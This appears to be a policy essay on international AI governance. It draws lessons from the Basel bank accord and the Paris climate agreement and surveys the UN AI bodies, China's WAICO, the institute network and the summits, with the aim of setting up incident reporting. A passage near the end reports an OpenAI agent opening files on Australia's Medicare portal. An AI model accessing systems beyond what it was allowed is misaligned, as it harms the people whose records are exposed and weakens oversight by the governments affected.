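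The order of events supports Oatley and Nabors's account of how the agreement came about. Volcker's arguments about safety produced no agreement in 1984, and the committee moved quickly only when its members' banks risked losing access to New York and London. Kapstein also gives powerful states an important role, so the two accounts are closer on this point than they first appear.

The claim that nobody else gained is weaker. Britain joined without being threatened, and its banks had to meet the same standard. Japan won a concession on hidden reserves that was large enough for its banks to reach the 8 per cent ratio while the stock market was rising. Blom cites off-the-record interviews from the 1990s that contradict the idea that the United States succeeded in pushing costs onto its competitors. Japanese banks suffered later, when falling share prices reduced their capital, but that is poor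 evidence of what American officials intended in 1987. Bank failures also spread across borders, so other countries gained something from safer banks even if they had not asked for the rules.

For AI, how the agreement was reached matters more than who profited from it. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme, in which members refuse trade with countries that fail to regulate AI, relies on the same kind of pressure. But the American threat worked because Japanese banks badly wanted to be in New York. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so China could do it little harm by threatening to exclude it. Washington and Beijing could put more pressure on developers in third countries by making a common safety test a condition for selling in either market. That would affect only a small part of frontier AI development and do nothing about open-weight models.

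### The climate announcement of 2014

President Obama and President Xi announced their climate targets together in Beijing on 12 November 2014. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28 per cent from their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and said it would try to reach the peak earlier. It also planned to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by 2030.

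The United States and China, the two largest emitters, had each long used the other as a reason to hold back on cutting emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required only industrialized countries to make cuts. That year the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that placed no limits on developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Chinese officials answered that rich countries had caused most of the warming and should act first. After the joint announcement, neither country could keep using the other as a reason to wait.

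The bank regulators had agreed on a common rule, but the two presidents each chose a target that suited his own country, and neither could demand anything if the other missed. Other governments could easily imitate the announcement because they did not have to accept terms that the United States and China had written. By the time the Paris conference opened a year later, more than 180 countries had submitted pledges.

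The announcement was only one cause of this. Governments had been negotiating a new agreement through the UN since 2011, and in 2013 they decided that each would propose its own contribution. The European Union had settled its target three weeks before the presidents spoke. As with chemical weapons, the two powers removed an obstacle in a larger negotiation that was already under way.

Earlier climate agreements had sorted countries into fixed groups with different duties. The US and Chinese presidents instead referred to responsibilities "in light of different national circumstances", which can change as a country grows richer. The Paris Agreement adopted the same phrase.

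### The United States leaves twice

The Paris Agreement obliges its members to submit a new target every five years and to report on their progress, but not to meet the target. This suited Obama, who could accept such an agreement on his own authority but would probably have needed the Senate's consent for binding cuts. On the last day of the conference, American lawyers noticed that the final draft read that developed countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide targets. They insisted on "should", and the organizers changed the word as a technical correction.

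Obama and Xi formally brought their countries into the Paris Agreement in Hangzhou, China, on 3 September 2016. To take effect, the agreement needed at least 55 members that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's emissions. The United States and China accounted for about 38 per cent, and the European Union and others soon supplied the rest. The agreement took effect on 4 November, four days before Americans elected Donald Trump.

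The timing mattered because no member could give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but it remained a member until 4 November 2020. President Biden brought it back in February 2021. Trump gave notice again as soon as he could, in January 2025, and the second withdrawal took effect a year later.

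No other country followed the United States out on either occasion. Other members continued to submit targets, and in September 2025 Xi announced that China would cut its emissions by 7 to 10 per cent from their peak by 2035. So an agreement that began partly with two states has survived the departure of one of them. But although the United States remained in the agreement until 2020, Trump stopped carrying out the American target in 2017 and made no further payments towards the $3 billion that Obama had promised to a fund for poorer countries.

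The bilateral channel was much more fragile than the wider agreement. It shrank during Trump's first term and revived in 2021 under two veteran envoys, John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua. China suspended it in August 2022 over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan and reopened it after Biden and Xi met that November. A year later the envoys issued a joint statement supporting the goal of tripling the world's renewable energy capacity by 2030, which a UN conference adopted a few weeks afterwards. The channel became inactive again when Trump returned to office.

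### Did AI research do better without leaders?

In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li argues that climate cooperation depended on sponsorship by leaders and contracted when Trump withdrew it. AI research exchanges, Li argues, never had such sponsorship to lose. Li's main example is the dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua, which private foundations pay for. It has held twelve rounds since October 2019, through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of president.

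The argument is right about what survived, but it compares official climate talks with private AI talks. Official AI talks depended just as much on leaders, since the 2024 Geneva channel closed when Biden left office. Some unofficial climate work continued without the White House. Governor Jerry Brown of California met Xi in Beijing within days of Trump's announcement in 2017, and two years later he helped found a climate institute in California that worked with Tsinghua. In both fields, unofficial work seems to have survived changes of leader better than official talks did.

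Li gives other reasons for the resilience of AI exchanges, such as the lack of an established scientific body like the UN's climate panel, which would mean researchers keep meeting because nobody else is doing the work. That may be true, but climate scientists also kept cooperating through their panel, so an official body evidently doesn't make research exchanges more fragile.

The private AI exchanges have also had little influence on policy, as China Focus acknowledges. The Brookings and Tsinghua experts have written a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions side by side, but no procedure brings it to the American office that sets technical standards. Li doubted that an official framework for AI cooperation would follow under Trump. The two governments have since agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel because their presidents took an interest. Experts can keep definitions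 and contacts ready for when leaders take an interest, but the climate and AI records both suggest that experts cannot create that interest themselves.

### Authority before the agreement

The bank capital and climate agreements differed mainly in what their founders could enforce at home. When American and British regulators met in 1986, both could already require banks to hold more capital. Changes of president and prime minister had little effect on the accord because its terms had become part of the rules that examiners applied every day.

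Obama had no comparable law for carbon emissions. His plan for power stations relied on a disputed reading of an older clean air law. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in February 2016, seven months before he joined the Paris Agreement, and Trump's officials later repealed it. Partly because cheap natural gas had replaced coal, American emissions were about 20 per cent below their 2005 level by 2024, so the country almost certainly missed its 2025 target. China was better placed to carry out its pledge because its five-year plans already set targets that provincial officials had to meet.

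Authority is only part of the explanation. Once Congress had acted, American banks had a reason to support an international agreement because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules, while many oil and coal companies wanted no rules at all. Cutting emissions also affects nearly everyone who drives a car or heats a house, whereas the Basel rules applied directly only to banks. In this respect frontier AI is closer to banking, because a few companies do most of the development and a regulator could know all of them.

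Neither case gives much reason to expect that talks between two founding countries will lead them to build authority at home. The United States strengthened its bank regulators before it negotiated, and its climate pledges never produced a lasting law on emissions. The evidence is stronger for countries that joined later, since many of them introduced their first formal capital rules because of the bank accord.

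Neither the United States nor China has an AI supervisor with powers like those of a bank regulator, so an agreement between them today would resemble the climate announcement. They could make it somewhat more durable by copying the delay on withdrawal, which would at least give a new president time to reconsider.

A better model for Congress is the 1983 law, which imposed a duty on American banks and required officials to seek the same duty abroad. If Congress required AI companies to report serious incidents, it could also instruct the Commerce Department to seek matching rules in China and elsewhere. Companies that complained about unfair competition would then have a reason to want the negotiations to succeed.

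## The wider AI bodies that already exist, and who would join a new one

As of 4 December 2026, no international body obliges governments to warn each other about AI incidents. But several bodies already bring governments together to discuss AI, so a US-China channel might gain members by joining one. There are five main candidates.

| Body | Members | Staff or money | Washington | Beijing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
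| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts | UN staff within existing budgets; voluntary gifts | Voted against appointing the experts | Voted for them |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | As for the panel | Calls it an overreach, but took part | Supports it |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | 38 signatories | Headquarters in Shanghai; budget unclear | Outside | Founder and host |
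| Network of national AI institutes | Nine countries and the European Union at its founding | The institutes' own staff | Founding member | Outside |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | The host government | Rejected the Paris text, backed New Delhi's | Backed both |

None of the five can order a government or a company to do anything.

### The UN panel and the Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created both UN bodies through a 2025 resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which members adopted without a vote. The resolution limits them to non-military AI, so neither could take up the Shenzhen understanding about human involvement in military decisions.

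The panel's experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They summarize existing research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add short briefs. They have no right to test models or to demand information from companies. The resolution allows no more than two experts from any one country, so at most four of the 40 can be American or Chinese.

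Those two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, roughly 75 per cent in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The figures come from the panel's first report, as summarized in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). The panel also found that the software tasks AI agents can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lag behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicize the evidence. The lack of recommendations probably makes the report easier for Washington and Beijing to accept, but it means governments have to work out their response somewhere else.

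The Dialogue is supposed to be that place. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first meeting in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The meeting produced a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, but no promises to report incidents or test models. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas where the co-chairs saw views converging: AI's promise for development, the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, the protection of human rights, especially children's, and the need for international cooperation.

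*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three legal scholars who read the delegations' statements, reaches a similar conclusion. It finds that the delegations said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. Delegations were divided even over human rights, which the European Union, Australia and Uruguay stressed and several others never mentioned. The scholars think universal access to AI is the subject most likely to produce commitments. Written submissions before the meeting also suggest this. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

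The Dialogue meets again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs have to consult governments and seek "common understandings on priority areas". That is the best chance to get the UN to endorse a common form for incident notices, as Costa Rica has in effect proposed. It may also be the last chance for a while, because the Dialogue's mandate currently covers only one more meeting, according to participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize. In its session that starts in September 2027, the General Assembly can decide whether to continue both bodies.

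### China's organization

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement describes an independent intergovernmental organization that will keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). By November the agreement had 38 signatories, and China had become the first to formally approve it, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

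WAICO therefore has a founding text and members, but it is unclear whether it legally exists yet. The Russian site Klerk.ru says the agreement takes effect on 26 November. Russia's decree approving the agreement took effect the same day, so the site may have confused the two. In early November EconoTimes still described the organization as preparing to become fully operational.

WAICO's planned work is mostly about spreading AI. It would help members exchange technology and experience, align their national strategies, run joint research and training, and use AI in industry and medicine. None of this requires members to disclose accidents. China has separately promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

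None of WAICO's 29 original signatories were Western, but ten were African. Some of the experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarize dismissed WAICO as an exercise in optics, citing its lack of Western members and, mistakenly, a shortage of African ones. The list of signatories in Supercar Blondie's *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries* includes Kenya, which also helped found the network of AI institutes that the United States belongs to. A government in both groups could carry a message form or a definition from one to the other, though it could not commit either group.

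### The institutes and the summits

Nine countries and the European Union founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name leaves out "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names.

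The network has no treaty and no power over companies, but it is the only one of the five whose members employ people to test frontier models. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including on biology, before its release. In 2025 members tried out shared tests for AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Two laboratories can get different scores from the same model because they word the instructions differently or allow it a different number of attempts, and exercises like these help the institutes find such differences. American and Chinese testers would need to run similar exercises before they relied on each other's results.

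China is outside the network. Its association of institutes, CnAISDA, has many of the right members, but CAISI would probably need White House approval before testing anything with them.

The AI summits have had the opposite problem, because the United States and China both attend but agree to very little. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries including the United States and China signed a declaration that warned of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies, one of them Chinese, promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. A group of governments that did not include China also agreed to work on common risk thresholds in time for the next summit, in Paris, but no thresholds emerged there. The Paris statement of February 2025 focused on inclusive and sustainable AI, and the United States and Britain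 refused to sign it. In February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration in New Delhi.

The AI summits' statements gained signatories as they moved away from frontier risks. The summits' most useful product has been the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley and is also chaired by Bengio. Governments could publicly launch an incident agreement at a summit, but each host chooses its own theme, so the next host would have no obligation to follow up. Switzerland is due to host in 2027.

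### What nobody does yet

The table sets the existing bodies against the minimal institution's four functions.

| Function | Who does part of it now | Who could take it on | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definitions and severity scale | The OECD, which has a taxonomy of AI incidents | The UN Dialogue could endorse a scale that others had written | China's agreement |
| Incident notices | Nobody, between governments | Duty offices in each capital, later with a small shared staff | A duty to send them |
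| Answers after an alert | Nobody | The national institutes | Access to companies' logs, and a Chinese partner |
| Common test for help with weapons of mass destruction | The American and British institutes, for biology | The institute network | A Chinese institute, and permission to share methods |

The existing bodies are strongest on definitions and tests, which experts can work on without political approval for each step. Governments have not set up notices and answers because these involve admitting mistakes. A US-China channel that handled them would add something no wider body has, and could offer it to a wider body if it later joined one.

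Testing efforts may be easier to connect than the politics suggest. At the UN telecommunications agency's summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese state research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. An institute in Singapore or Kenya could accept the invitation and compare the Chinese methods with the network's. The results would be more useful if they covered dangerous capabilities as well as ordinary performance.

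### What Washington and Beijing reject

At the APEC summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump said, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," and added that the United States "won't allow that to happen" (News, *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China*, 2026).

American diplomats had already applied this view to the UN. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 experts and lost by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay on its side. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) also quotes her as saying that AI governance was "not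 a matter for the U.N. to dictate". Yet the Trump administration had let the founding resolution pass without a vote six months before, and the White House science adviser it sent to Geneva in July spoke about adoption and economic growth.

The United States is willing to sign joint statements on AI with many countries when it leads the group. In June, at a summit of its supply-chain initiative, Pax Silica, 34 other nations joined it in a statement on the opportunities of AI. On 15 November, four days before Trump's speech, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. So the administration objects to rules that a universal body would write for American companies. A promise by governments to pass on warnings would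 not control any model, and Trump has already agreed to a channel for such warnings with China. He could extend it to other countries without contradicting himself, although an adviser who disliked the idea could easily call it globalist.

Beijing speaks much more warmly about global rules. In Shanghai in July, President Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also wanted "technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems", as quoted in Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But he objected to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). These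 objections were evidently aimed at American chip controls.

China voted for the UN panel and asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Capacity-building is popular with developing countries and requires nothing from Chinese laboratories. China can easily support bodies that cannot inspect or restrain anyone, so its UN votes do not show that it would accept a duty to report its own companies' accidents. Founding WAICO alongside the UN bodies also gives China an alternative if the UN does something it dislikes.

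The two positions agree on early warning but conflict over where to organize it. The United States is unlikely to join WAICO, and China is unlikely to join any body that grows out of Pax Silica.

### Four routes

The most direct route is to let other countries join the US-China text. In 2026, Asia Society's analysts and the Chinese think tank CICIR both looked to the United States and China to start wider rules. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua would extend the two countries' understanding on nuclear decisions to Britain, France and Russia.

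Only this route guarantees that both leading developers would be inside from the beginning. It also has the longest wait, because as of 4 December the two governments have published no text for anyone to join. They would also have to agree on whom to admit. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, but Beijing would refuse to let it sign as a state. Pax Silica dealt with Taiwan's position through a separate joint statement, and an incident agreement could let a technical office in Taipei exchange notices without signing anything.

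A second option is to attach the channel to an existing body, which would already have funded meetings and a settled membership. This fits Wyckoff's 2025 case for a network of institutions instead of a central one, and the view of a participant quoted anonymously by Tanner and colleagues, who thought the UN's most plausible role was to conduct an orchestra of existing bodies. But China is not in the institute network, which has the best technical staff, and the UN bodies include everyone but have no technical staff of their own.

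The two governments could avoid this problem by starting with a field in which both already belong to the specialist body. Participants in the same discussion mentioned reporting on AI risks to the financial system as one subject for US-China cooperation. American and Chinese bank supervisors, who sit together on the Basel Committee, could agree to tell each other when an AI agent disrupts a payment system and require their banks to supply the information. This agreement would not cover incidents at hospitals or ports, but it could start sooner than a general one and would show whether the two sides report honestly.

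Allies and middle powers could also begin without the US and China. In July, Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, urged governments not to wait for all 193 UN members before protecting children from AI. She pointed to coalitions of countries that had moved first on climate change and human rights (Donmez 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). In November, the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was "past time" to develop international frameworks. Neither set out a plan for an incident body, but their argument supports one. There is also a precedent in the IAEA, whose statute was first drafted by eight countries without the Soviet Union.

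These governments have more leverage than their share of computing power suggests. OpenAI and Anthropic want customers in Canada, Japan, Australia and Europe. If ten such governments each made prompt incident reports a condition of selling there, and used the same form, the companies would have to build a reporting system whether or not Congress required one. Chinese companies that sold there would have to follow the same rule. The main danger is retaliation, since Trump has threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considers unfair to American companies. Many of these countries also depend on American models. Tanner and colleagues report that several Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep their access after the June order that barred foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5. A modest reporting duty is less likely to provoke retaliation than a licence requirement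 or a fine based on worldwide sales.

The last route begins at the UN. The NYU Center on International Cooperation recommends a process spanning the first two meetings of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with governments consolidating points of agreement in the months between them. In *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, Mishra and Manger (2025) welcomed the founding resolution as a substantive step at a time when consensus was hard to find. The Global Network Initiative, a group of companies and civil society organizations, sees the Dialogue as a response to the growing imbalance of power between governments. It notes in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the choice of El Salvador and Estonia as the first co-chairs moved attention away from the Western countries that usually dominate such forums.

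Baerbock herself gave the best reason to doubt this route when she told an audience in Geneva that agreement among the 193 members was "almost impossible" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*). A majority could outvote the United States again, as it did in February, but a vote would not make an American company report anything. Participants in the Brookings discussion also expected little from the General Assembly unless the United States and China first cooperated on a specific issue.

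The UN is better suited to spreading an agreement than to writing the first draft. The other three routes can start smaller and can be pursued together. Middle powers could adopt a reporting form in 2027 while the SI Dialogue continues, and Washington and Beijing could later use that form because companies would already be filling it in. Starting with middle powers would also let other countries help write the terms, which they could not do if the two powers finished a text first. This approach would work less well for testing models for weapons capabilities, because the United States has secret knowledge that few allies share, and it would hardly work at all for limits on training.

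### Who gets a say

UN Secretary-General António Guterres told his hosts in Shanghai, where he was attending the launch of WAICO, that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). The UN similarly complains that countries with advanced AI industries have so far written most of the rules, while those most exposed to the consequences have had the least say, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026).

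Even Australia, a rich country and a close military ally of the United States, has this problem. When an OpenAI agent opened files on its Medicare portal, the Australian government learned of it from the company 84 days later. Australia was also a founding member of the institute network, but neither the membership nor the alliance gave it a right to be told.

The standard reply is that a body without the United States and China would govern little, which is clearly right for limits on training. All other countries together have about a tenth of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so even a perfect agreement among them would not apply to most frontier AI development. If the two powers would refuse to take part in a body where 191 other countries could outvote them, having any limit at all may require excluding those countries.

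The reply is much weaker for incidents. A victim's government holds half the evidence, so excluding it makes the channel less effective. The country where the developer is based also gives up very little by warning that government. So the founders can reasonably keep control over tests of their own companies' models while accepting a duty to inform anyone those models harm.

Washington and Beijing could write that duty into their first text in one sentence: a government that learns of a serious incident involving an AI system from its territory will warn any country whose systems the incident has reached. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents contains a similar promise. Australia could benefit without joining anything, though it could do little if either government broke its promise.

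Poorer countries would need more than this, because a notice about a software agent is of little use to a ministry with no one trained to interpret it. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the UN panel, told the Geneva meeting that countries in the Global South generally lack the capacity to assess the technology and audit its safety, Xinhua reports. The founders could offer to train duty officers in those countries and pay for an exercise each year. China could use some of its 5,000 training places for this, and the United States could offer places at CAISI. Most governments at Geneva wanted a much larger share of AI's benefits than this would give them. But the founders would also benefit from paying for the training, because trained officers could send useful warnings when incidents started in their own countries.
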